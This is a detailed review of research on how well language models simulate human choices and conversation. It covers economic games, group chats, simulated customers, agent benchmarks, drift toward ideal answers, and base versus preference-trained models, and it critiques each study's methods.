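|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% |
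| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, almost always retaliated against defection, so its high cooperation rate doesn't mean that others could exploit it indefinitely. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with partners who had just defected, which would reward exploitation.

The models differed most in the last of ten rounds, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and then never in the tenth. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20%, so Claude's choices in that round were more generous than people's, and Gemini's were closer to the self-interested ideal.

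### Generosity or the response to exploitation

Models are not consistently more or less generous than people. Simulated proposers offered from 2 to 45% of the pot in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games, and most of SILICA's models began the public goods game by contributing about as much as people do. A single model can also move from one extreme to the other when the wording changes.

Small models more consistently fail to respond to how other players behave. Ten of the eleven models in SILICA's public goods game didn't reduce their contributions, none of Gao and Raffo's five became much more cautious with changing partners, and only one of SILICA's responders refused exactly the offers it was better off refusing. Partners in the first two games were usually cooperative, so those results show too little caution more than a failure to retaliate. The third result is better evidence of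 a failure to retaliate, because the fixed offers exposed the models to bad treatment directly.

This failure doesn't extend to all models. Most of the recent large models that Affonso tested stopped cooperating as soon as a partner defected, and differed mainly in how willing they were to cooperate before that. But they were playing as themselves, and none of these studies had them simulate people whose partners defect. The practical risk is clearer for the small models that researchers can run cheaply in large numbers. With most of SILICA's models, a simulated community would keep contributing to a public good, or contribute more and more, while real groups gradually stop.

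## Simulated conversations and simulated customers

In an economic game, a model can recognize the rules and repeat what it has read about them. A chat between strangers or an argument with a shop has no payoff table or textbook solution, but models idealize people there too. This is clearest in how the simulated people talk. There is weaker evidence that they also make different choices from real people.

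### Group chats

For *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models produce 4,400 group chats. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 4 and two that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. In each chat, one model played all the participants, usually two to eight people. Either the model or crowdworkers wrote each participant's character description. The participants took turns discussing a set topic, such as whether national security requires government surveillance, and could write two or three sentences or stay silent.

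For comparison, the researchers used almost 20,000 human conversations from two public collections, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. These were online chats between pairs of paid crowdworkers, who either played invented characters or had first read articles on various subjects.

Bian and colleagues name three biases. In one, which they call social role bias, the models mostly invented people with prestigious jobs, even though the prompt asked for ordinary people who follow "real social distribution patterns".

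| Occupation | World's workers | Characters, by model | Job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farming, fishing, forestry and elementary jobs | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

Comparing the models' characters with the whole world's workforce probably exaggerates the error, because the prompts were in English and a far smaller share of people in rich countries work on farms. Still, the characters resemble people in books more than people in the workforce, which suggests that the bias comes at least partly from the training text.

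The primacy effect means that early topics dominate the rest of the chat. In one example, the first speaker mentions a park, and everyone else keeps talking about picnics and relaxing there. The instructions may explain much of this. They repeated the topic at every turn and told participants to stay silent if they had nothing relevant to add. The crowdworkers playing characters, by contrast, were supposed to get to know each other, which involves changing the subject.

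Positivity bias is the closest of the three to idealization. Bian and colleagues scored each message with a program that counts positive and negative words. Every model's messages were more positive than the human ones, except that o3's did not differ significantly from the human messages in TopicalChat. The simulated messages also contained fewer words of disagreement and more words about thinking and reasons. When Llama 3.1 8B simulated groups of more than five, the tone became more positive as the group grew.

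Part of the gap in tone could come from message length, because this kind of score tends to rise when a friendly message gets longer. But paid strangers making small talk are probably more polite than colleagues or relatives, so a comparison with everyday conversation might show a larger gap.

The researchers also found that highly rated answers in two datasets used for preference training had a more positive tone than poorly rated ones. This fits the idea that preference training makes models too positive, but it is only a correlation. People may dislike an answer that begins with an apology because it fails to help them, whatever its tone.

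Nobody in these chats had anything to win, lose or decide, so the study shows how simulated people talk but not what they would choose.

### Three months of real behaviour

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with records of what people said and what they chose. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, covers 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou from September to November 2025. The records include which videos they watched and liked, what they searched for and bought, and what they wrote to customer service.

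Each of the 6,000 test questions gave a model a short profile of the user, part of the user's history and a new situation. The model then had to predict, for example, whether the user would like a video, how long they would watch it or what they would next write to a shop. The best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three human annotators averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks.

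For yes-or-no actions, the score combines the share of predicted actions that happened with the share of real actions that the model predicted. Answering "yes" every time, without considering the user, would score about 16 on the video questions. The models scored 18 to 33, so the weakest did barely better than that, and the annotators scored 50.

The models scored low partly because they expected too much activity. Users took fewer than 10% of the opportunities to like, share, buy and so on. Chen and colleagues report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60%, but do not make clear whether they mean percent or percentage points. The human annotators overestimated it too. Their published results on the video questions imply that they predicted about 50% more actions than took place. If the models' figure is in percent, the models were no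 worse than people in this respect.

It is also debatable whether this error counts as idealization. Someone who likes every video and buys every product is ideal for a seller, but isn't especially rational or good.

The paper's term "utopian tendency" refers to a different result, from the customer service conversations. Real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the simulated messages were mostly neutral or positive. The models also hedged more and blamed the shop less. Their typical phrases included "Could you" and "May I ask", whereas real users wrote about refunds, fakes and missing items. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the emotions, so its biases could affect the result. However, the researchers had removed hate speech and other harmful content from the records, which probably made the real users look more polite than they were.

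In one published example, a woman's electric comb had not arrived, and she had threatened to have Kuaishou fine the shop before an employee joined the chat and asked how to help. Her real reply was "From September twenty second until now, your electric comb still has not been shipped?" Gemini 3 Flash's version was "Sorry, why hasn't it been shipped yet?" The model kept the question but made the wronged customer apologize.

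The other ten models went the opposite way. All ten mentioned a complaint or report, which the woman did not do in this message, and GPT-4o asked whether the staff were pretending to be deaf. The models probably picked up the threat from her previous message. Models can therefore simulate an angry customer when the conversation contains anger, even if they are too polite on average.

### Buying, refusing and leaving

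A customer's tone doesn't always match their decision to buy or stay loyal. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) tried to separate tone from decisions using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment.

Up to three times in a conversation, the simulator received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points too high for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too high for those who didn't. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and were considering the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. The simulated customers showed more interest than real ones but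 did not decide to buy more often.

Some of the difference between the two groups would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose that at some point in the conversation, half of all customers ask about the price and half say they are busy. If a simulator reproduces this mix exactly, its customers will seem too keen compared with the people who later leave and too reluctant compared with those who later pay, because it has no information about which people will do which. But this simulator's customers were too keen on average in both groups, so it also had a real bias.

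That bias seems easier to fix than Liang Chen suggests. Telling the simulator it could be uninterested or impatient cut the average error to about a fifth, but hardly changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers. Liang Chen takes this as evidence that better prompts cannot solve the problem, but the same result would appear if the simulator had roughly the right mix of reactions and could not predict who would leave.

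Despite its title, the study also can't show whether simulated customers leave too rarely. Every comparison used a point where the real customer had written another message, so none covered the point where a customer stopped writing.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 31,865 Amazon sessions from real shoppers for *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, and only 14% ended in a purchase. The simulated customers in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. But they had a shopping task to complete, and adding a product to the cart is not the same as buying it, so the gap is weak evidence of how willing they were to buy.

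The evidence that simulated people are too polite is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make different choices from real people. Models overpredict likes and purchases on Kuaishou and underpredict resistance to a sales pitch, but none of these studies establishes that simulated customers complain less often than real ones or forgive a company more readily.

### Testing AI agents on simulated customers

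Companies and researchers use simulated customers to test AI agents before real people use them. If the simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, the agents will look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this on τ-bench, a popular test in which an agent handles requests to airlines and online shops. They had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

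The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people than with humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions.

The simulated customers were more polite than human ones and gave more complete information. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. In one task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The human customer repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway. In this example, GPT-4o differed from the human in its decision as well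 as its tone, but the researchers picked the example to illustrate the problem.

The 14-point gap doesn't mean that the agent let down that many more people, because τ-bench counts a task as completed only if the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as expected. The human customers judged 71% of the officially failed conversations successful. Some customers may have accepted a solution the test's designers had not planned for.

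Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Lost in Simulation*, using GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the retail tasks. They found the customer at fault in 62% of sampled failures with real people and 40% of those with simulated users. Real people more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it, so the simulated users were more competent as well as more polite.

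Simulated users did not make every task easier, though. On tasks of moderate difficulty, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated users but did so 31% of the time with Americans. This second result is partly due to the researchers defining the hardest tasks as those the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts. It would probably have succeeded at some of them on a sixth.

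The simulation also represented some customers better than others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English, and 39% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American English. Across the difficulty levels, the simulated success rates were off by an average of 12 points for the white customers and 20 for the Black customers. A company that relied on simulated customers would miss that its agent served these Black customers worse.

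Training sales agents on simulated customers may reward the wrong tactics. In Liang Chen's data, simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time after a sales pitch, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained this way could learn to pitch more often than real customers would tolerate.

Asking people whether simulated customers seem realistic may not reveal such errors, because a conversation can be believable even if few real customers would have behaved that way. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tests complaint-handling agents on simulated customers, whom annotators with service-industry experience rated 4.12 out of 5 for realism.

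Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the same agents still perform better.

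## Whether answers drift from the average towards the ideal

Models overestimate how much people give in the dictator game, and some simulate customers who apologize for a shop's mistake. Both errors may come from the text that models are trained on. Obituaries praise people's good deeds, textbooks print the correct solution instead of the wrong ones that most readers reach, and editors remove mistakes before publication. A model may therefore learn a mixture of what people do and what they should do.

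In the dictator game, people consider an equal split the most appropriate division, as Niszczota and Antoniou explain, but they give away only about 28% of the money. A model that has learned from writing about both the ideal and the actual behavior could predict something in between, such as 35 or 40%.

This explanation could cover rationality as well as generosity, because people who write about gambles often recommend maximizing expected value, and people who write about sharing often recommend fairness. But that flexibility also makes it hard to refute. Text also contains many crimes, complaints and villains, so it isn't obvious that it portrays people as better than they are overall. A good test needs questions for which both the average answer and the ideal answer are known.

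### Measuring the drift

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, asked models for three numbers about each of many concepts. For television, they asked in separate conversations for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, for the ideal number, and simply for a number of hours. They call the third answer a sample. Their measure of drift is

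drift = (average − answer) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|.

The sign term is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so movement towards the ideal always counts as positive. In an example from the first version of the study, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and an answer of 2.5. The answer was 1 hour below the average and the ideal was 1.5 hours below it, so the drift is 0.67. The drift would be 0 if the model had answered with the average and 1 if it had answered with the ideal.

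The drift is also the weight the ideal would have if the answer were a simple mixture of the ideal and the average. Two thirds of the ideal plus one third of the average gives 2.5 hours. In the standard dictator experiments, people gave 30.6% and GPT-4 forecast 42.4%. If the ideal is 50%, the drift is 0.61.

That calculation uses the true average, however, while Sivaprasad and colleagues use the model's own estimate of the average. If that estimate is already too flattering, their measure doesn't detect the error. The dictator forecasts also fit the mixture only on average, since GPT-4 predicted fewer equal splits than people made.

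### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called glubbing so that they could control both the average and the ideal. Their prompt listed the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, about 45 on average, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and longer hours earned better grades. In another, doctors warned of health risks and shorter hours earned better grades. In a third, hours near the average earned the best grades. The researchers then asked each model 100 times for the average and 100 times to pick a number.

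| Model | Number picked when the ideal is low | When the ideal is near the average | When the ideal is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

When asked for the average, every model came within about half an hour of 45. The numbers they picked usually moved towards the ideal, but unevenly. The GPT and Llama models' picks fell by 7 to 10 hours when the ideal was low and rose by only 1 to 2 hours when it was high. The two Mistral models' picks rose by 9 hours when the ideal was high, but also rose slightly when it was low. The paper marks Mixtral's rise in the low-ideal condition as statistically significant, although it is away from the ideal.

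A model might also take the grades and the doctors' advice as hints about which number the researcher wants. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten wordings. In one, they told the model to make sure its number followed the distribution. Its answers then averaged 42.9 hours when the ideal was low and 47.8 when it was high, so a drift of 2 to 3 hours remained, which is small given that the listed hours ranged from below 20 to about 80.

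People do something similar. The paper retells an experiment by Adam Bear and colleagues in which 1,200 participants saw amounts of an invented activity with health grades and then reported the first number that came to mind. Their numbers also moved towards the ideal. The best-fitting formula was

P(*x*) ∝ *f*(*x*) × exp(*v*(*x*)),

where *f*(*x*) is how common the number *x* is and *v*(*x*) is how good it is. If two numbers are equally common and one is better by 1 unit, the better one comes to mind about 2.7 times as often.

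If writers who describe normal behaviour from memory shift it towards the ideal, a model could learn the drift from text that describes people as well as from text that gives moral advice. None of these experiments tests this.

### Answers near three

The 2024 version also tested GPT-4 on 40 everyday quantities, such as hours of sleep and lies told in a week. For the third answer, the researchers told the model to be spontaneous and give the first number that came to mind. In 24 of the 36 cases they analysed, this answer was on the ideal side of the average. That would be unlikely if each side had an even chance, but many of the answers make no sense.

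| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 67.3% | 0% | 3.35% |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144 | 30 | 3.05 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 |

Of the 36 answers, 28 were between 2 and 5. The researchers repeated the test with the model set to give its most probable answer every time. All 40 answers were then between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3. When asked for a spontaneous number, GPT-4 seems to have named a small one, whatever the question was about.

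Small answers usually counted as drift towards the ideal, because GPT-4's ideal was below its average for 30 of the 36 quantities. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side of the average 26 times, two more than GPT-4. The experiment is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 drifts towards the ideal.

The wording was also flawed because it asked for the number of hours of television "for a person to watch", which sounds like a request for advice and matches the question about the ideal. Even the television example is doubtful, because an appendix to the 2025 version gives GPT-4's answer to that question as 3.5 hours, the same as its average, which means there was no drift.

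### Five hundred concepts

The main experiment in the 2025 version uses plain questions, such as how many hours of television a person watches, and no longer requests a spontaneous number. It covers 500 concepts, including school, health, money and politics. GPT-4 failed to answer for 10 of them and gave the same average and ideal for 46. Its answer was on the ideal side of its average for 304 of the other 444, or 68%. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' online summary, reports the same tendency across 15 models.

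The new wording removes the likely cause of the threes from this result. The hint of advice may remain, because the appendix lists many concepts in forms such as "Number of glasses of water to drink in a day". The paper lists all 500 concepts but prints GPT-4's individual answers only for the original set, so readers can't check how sensible the new answers are.

The comparison with people also uses the old answers. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between GPT-4's drift and people's on the original concepts, and concluded that the model's values don't match human ones. But most of GPT-4's answers in that comparison are close to 3, so the correlation provides almost no evidence about values. The ideals that GPT-4 and people stated agree much better, falling on the same side of the average for 30 of the 35 quantities that both judged. GPT-4 was stricter, however, and gave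 an ideal of zero for 19 quantities, while people did so for only one. For example, people's ideal share of high school students who drink underage was about 14%, while GPT-4's was zero.

Even an unbiased answer may also be more likely to fall on one side of the average than the other. Suppose most people get no parking tickets in a year and a few get several. A typical person then gets fewer than the average, so a model that accurately describes a typical person will seem to drift towards the ideal of zero. If the number of books people read in a year is skewed the same way, an accurate answer would seem to drift away from the ideal, because reading more is better. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of concepts tested.

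Separate results for concepts with high and low ideals would help rule out other explanations. If answers rose above the average whenever the ideal was higher, neither lopsided quantities nor a tendency to give small numbers could explain the rise. The glubbing experiment provides some evidence of this kind. All six models gave higher numbers when the ideal was high, although the difference was less than 2 hours for four of them.

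Two smaller experiments also suggest that answers drift from the average towards the ideal. In one, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate was on the ideal side of the average it had given, usually because it was shorter. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that this could harm patients. But the published estimates are only about two days shorter than the averages overall, and some of the difference may be rounding, as when GPT-4 gave an average of 12.5 weeks and then estimated 12.

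In the other, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of teachers, grandmothers, dogs and other examples. One described a 25-year-old teacher who captivates her students and inspires all of them to succeed. GPT-4 gave her 1 out of 7 as an average teacher, 7 as an ideal one and 6.5 as a prototypical one. Across the concepts, 39 of 46 prototypicality ratings differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal. "Prototypical" can mean exemplary as well as typical, so the wording may explain part of this shift. Still, a model that treats the inspiring teacher as the standard case could easily describe teachers as better than they are.

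### Knowing an average without answering from it

In the glubbing experiment, the models reported the average correctly but still picked different numbers. A wrong answer from a simulated person therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the facts. DeepSeek-R1 similarly cited the usual human offers in the ultimatum game and then offered far less, although this drift was towards self-interest.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, and links the gap to post-training. Its evidence includes the probabilities that the models assign to possible answers before giving one. With such a gap, a model could accurately forecast how much people give in the dictator game, yet give half every time it plays the dictator.

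Repeating one answer is a different failure from drift. It moves a model towards the ideal only if the repeated answer is the ideal one, and a model that always gives nothing would underestimate people's generosity. But the two failures are easy to confuse in experiments that report only an average, and both can affect the same answers.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking a model for the average or the whole distribution, but the model's description can still be wrong. GPT-4's forecasts for dictator games described 1,000 people at a time and still overestimated how generous they would be. If a model has accurate information about how people behave but answers with the ideal, that can explain errors in simulated choices. It can't explain those forecasts unless the ideal also distorts what the model states as fact.

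GPT-4's stated averages in the 2024 experiment show no clear drift towards the ideal. It put the share of students who cheat on an exam at 67%, twice the 33% that people guessed. But it put the share of people in a city who drive drunk at 1.4%, while people guessed 11.3%. The human figures are also guesses, so this comparison can't show which were closer to the truth.

### Base models and larger models

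If the drift comes from pretraining text, base models should already show it. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of five Llama models. The table gives the share of concepts for which the model's answer was on the ideal side of the average.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
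| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Every base model except the smallest Llama 2 had a share significantly above half. Larger models in each series had higher shares, though Llama 2's 13B and 70B base versions differed negligibly. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the drift seems to begin with the training text and that preference training strengthens it, but they write in their discussion of limitations that its origin needs further study.

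The growth may partly reflect more reliable answers. These shares measure how often answers fall on the ideal side of the average, not how far they fall from it. If a small model answers erratically, its answers will fall on both sides about equally often, which hides any drift. A larger model with the same drift but less noise would have a higher share. Post-training could raise the share in the same way, because base models are worse at answering direct questions. To distinguish stronger drift from more reliable answers, researchers would need to compare the size of the drift with how much each model's answers vary between attempts.

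The base models' results suggest that post-training isn't necessary for the drift, subject to the doubts about wording and lopsided quantities. But they can't show that human writing alone produces the drift if the training text also contains chatbot output, because a base model can pick up the habits of post-trained models from copies of chatbot conversations. This is less of a concern for Llama 2 than for newer base models, because Llama 2 was released in July 2023 and most of the text available for training it predated ChatGPT.

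An earlier study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), found less support for the text explanation. The researchers wrote everyday versions of the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and other conflicts with the help of online workers and a version of GPT-3. For example, someone with money might have to decide how much to share with a friend in trouble. Models then chose among a few possible actions. Larger post-trained versions of GPT-3 more often chose equal splits, cooperation and punishments that fitted the offence.

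Chan and colleagues suggest that examples of fair dealing in the training text could explain this, if larger models are better at learning common patterns. But GPT-3 models without this post-training showed no such trend with size, so the researchers conclude that post-training plays a crucial role.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked for facts about people, while Chan and colleagues asked what someone in a story should do, and a model can recommend fairness without predicting that people will be fair. Chan and colleagues' scenarios also varied in quality. When the researchers checked a sample of the prisoner's dilemmas GPT-3 had written, they disagreed with the online workers' assessments of 85% of the sample.

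They also told the models to take on different characters. When told to act as a game theorist, the largest post-trained model chose far fewer equal splits and cooperated much less, so it had learned the self-interested solutions as well as the fair ones. Telling it to be wise, altruistic or tough but fair made little difference, which suggests that its default answers were already close to what it would predict for such people.

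## Comparing models before and after preference training

Post-training strengthened the drift towards the ideal in all five Llama models that Sivaprasad and colleagues tested. But they measured drift from each model's own estimate of the average, not from what people do. To test whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting people, researchers have to compare both versions' predictions with recorded choices.

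In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 human decisions. Each pair was a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The base model usually predicted people better in games with several rounds, while the post-trained model was usually better for single decisions. Shapira and colleagues attribute both results to a normative bias. They argue that post-training teaches models to predict behavior that people approve of, which helps only where people behave that way. The result for repeated games is robust, but it does not establish this explanation.

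### The games

Three of the four kinds of game come from GLEE, a collection of games that people played on a website against language models. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which can lose value with each round. If they never agree, both get nothing. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality, so the buyer has to judge how much to trust the description. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and the player responding to an offer can also leave to trade with someone else.

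The fourth kind consists of two games, each played for ten rounds with two options per player. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The other is the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. In each game, 195 people played against choices that earlier researchers had obtained from GPT-4.

Nobody in these records played against another person. GLEE's website gave the opponent a name such as Alice and didn't reveal that it was a model. Players of the other two games knew they might be facing a model. People may respond differently to a model's offers and arguments than to a person's, and it is unclear whether this favours base or post-trained models.

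### Reading a forecast from word probabilities

The prompt describes the rules, the participant's role and everything that has happened so far, and it stops mid-line where the decision belongs. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next word are 0.54 for "accept" and 0.36 for "reject", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The forecast is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or a 60% chance that the person accepts. Researchers can use the same method for base and post-trained models because the model doesn't have to write anything.

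Shapira and colleagues then calculated the correlation between these forecasts and the actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each acceptance would score well below 1. For example, if people accept half the offers with a probability of 70% and the other half with a probability of 30%, these probabilities have a correlation of only 0.4 with the individual decisions.

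Two filters removed unreliable comparisons. The first excluded a pair of models from a game if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the total probability on average. The second excluded a pair if both models had correlations below 0.3. Of 480 possible comparisons, 235 remained. The second filter depends on how well the models did, so it could distort the result, but the base models also did clearly better without any filter.

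| Game | Base model better | Post-trained model better | Same counts without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 | 100 and 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 | 87 and 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 | 94 and 26 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 | 99 and 21 |
| All four | 213 | 22 | 380 and 100 |

In these comparisons, the post-trained models received the prompt in the chat format they had learned, while the base models received plain text. This difference doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received plain text or both received the chat format, which the base models had not been trained on.

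The result also held when the wording of the prompt changed. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions in the bargaining and negotiation games, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. In the version that explicitly asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 to 3. But base models needed the unfinished line at the end of the prompt. With looser endings such as "Answer:", they usually predicted a word that was not a decision, which made the forecasts unusable.

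The 235 comparisons aren't independent, because a quarter of the pairs come from Alibaba's Qwen series and some models appear in two pairs. But base models did better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest model families, and some of the differences were large. In the bargaining game, the correlation between forecasts and people's decisions was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.03 for the post-trained version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it fell from 0.35 to −0.36. Reversing that post-trained model's forecasts would have made them about as good as the base model's, so the model was clearly responding to something relevant in the offers.

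### Where post-trained models predict better

In the first round of the GLEE games, when the players have no history, post-trained models beat base models by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the lead in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

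Shapira and colleagues infer that base models are better at predicting how people react to each other over time, for example by retaliating or rewarding trust. A simpler explanation is that base models are good at continuing patterns. By the tenth round of the persuasion game, the prompt contains nine of the buyer's own decisions, and a model that predicts more of the same could do well without modeling trust. This explanation fits bargaining less well, because the first acceptance ends the game, so all the person's earlier responses are refusals. Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that each person repeats their last choice, would show how much of the base models' advantage comes from continuing patterns.

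Post-trained models also predicted single decisions better than base models did. Shapira and colleagues used about 93,000 human choices from 2,416 games in which two players choose once between two options. After filtering, post-trained models were more accurate in 57 comparisons and base models in 14. The post-trained models' forecasts were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so moving towards it should improve a forecast.

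However, the paper's detailed results don't fit this account. The listed correlations between each model and human choices in the one-shot games are all between −0.13 and 0.16, so none of the 71 pairs should have passed a filter that requires at least 0.3. Either the list or the analysis contains an error, and until someone resolves it, the 57 to 14 result deserves little weight.

The lottery result is more secure. Post-trained models won by 62 to 28 on Marantz and Plonsky's lotteries. Shapira and colleagues report using verbal descriptions of each lottery, but their example states outcomes and probabilities, such as a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2. If the descriptions included such numbers, a tendency to favor expected value could have contributed to the win, but we can't tell from the win count alone whether it did.

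Post-training seems to have helped mostly where the base model did poorly on the lottery task. The correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.61 for Gemma 7B and from 0.48 to 0.82 for Yi-34B. The five Qwen base models with at least 32 billion parameters already had correlations of 0.76 to 0.81, and all five did slightly better than their post-trained versions. The best base model and the best post-trained model performed almost equally well.

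### How rewards change the probabilities

Shapira and colleagues base their explanation on the mathematics of preference training. The usual method maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the solution. If *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of an answer *x* and *r*(*x*) is its reward, the new probability is

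*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and *Z* is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With a large β, all the factors are close to 1 and little changes. With a small β, the answer with the highest reward takes over.

Suppose a base model imitates dictator game players fairly well and gives away 25% on average (an invented figure). The judges in preference training like an equal split best and dislike giving nothing.

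| Share given | Starting probability | Reward/β | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 1.34 | 59% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.14 | 6% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.29, gives the last column. Average giving rises from 25% to about 39%, although the training gave the model no new information about dictators.

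The average is close to GPT-4's forecast of 42% for real dictator games, but the pattern of choices is very different. GPT-4 predicted too few equal splits and far too many people who give everything. If its base model had forecast people accurately, the formula would require a reward/β about 1.4 higher for giving everything than for giving nothing, and no extra reward for an equal split. Judges are unlikely to have such preferences, because people consider an equal split more appropriate than a larger gift. Some set of rewards can produce almost any change, so the formula explains an error only if researchers know the rewards.

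The formula also applies to whatever the judges score, which in the example is the model's own gifts. When a model writes a forecast for 1,000 people, the judges score that forecast, and a judge who prefers generous dictators may still reward a believable account of selfish ones.

Xiao and colleagues focus on a different consequence. Training can exaggerate the majority preference even when the reward reflects the judges' preferences exactly. Suppose a starting model chooses answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and 70% of judges also prefer A. With β set to 1, the trained model chooses A with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 84%, because the method in effect counts A's popularity twice. This makes forecasts too one-sided but not necessarily too kind, since training would increase defection if both the starting model and the judges favoured it.

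### Two meanings of "normative"

The normative-bias explanation combines two ideals that often conflict. Shapira and colleagues treat the Nash equilibrium as the norm when they discuss the one-shot games, but cooperative, fair and socially appropriate conduct when they discuss preference training. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a model can't move towards both ideals. The published correlations and win counts don't show which way the forecasts moved.

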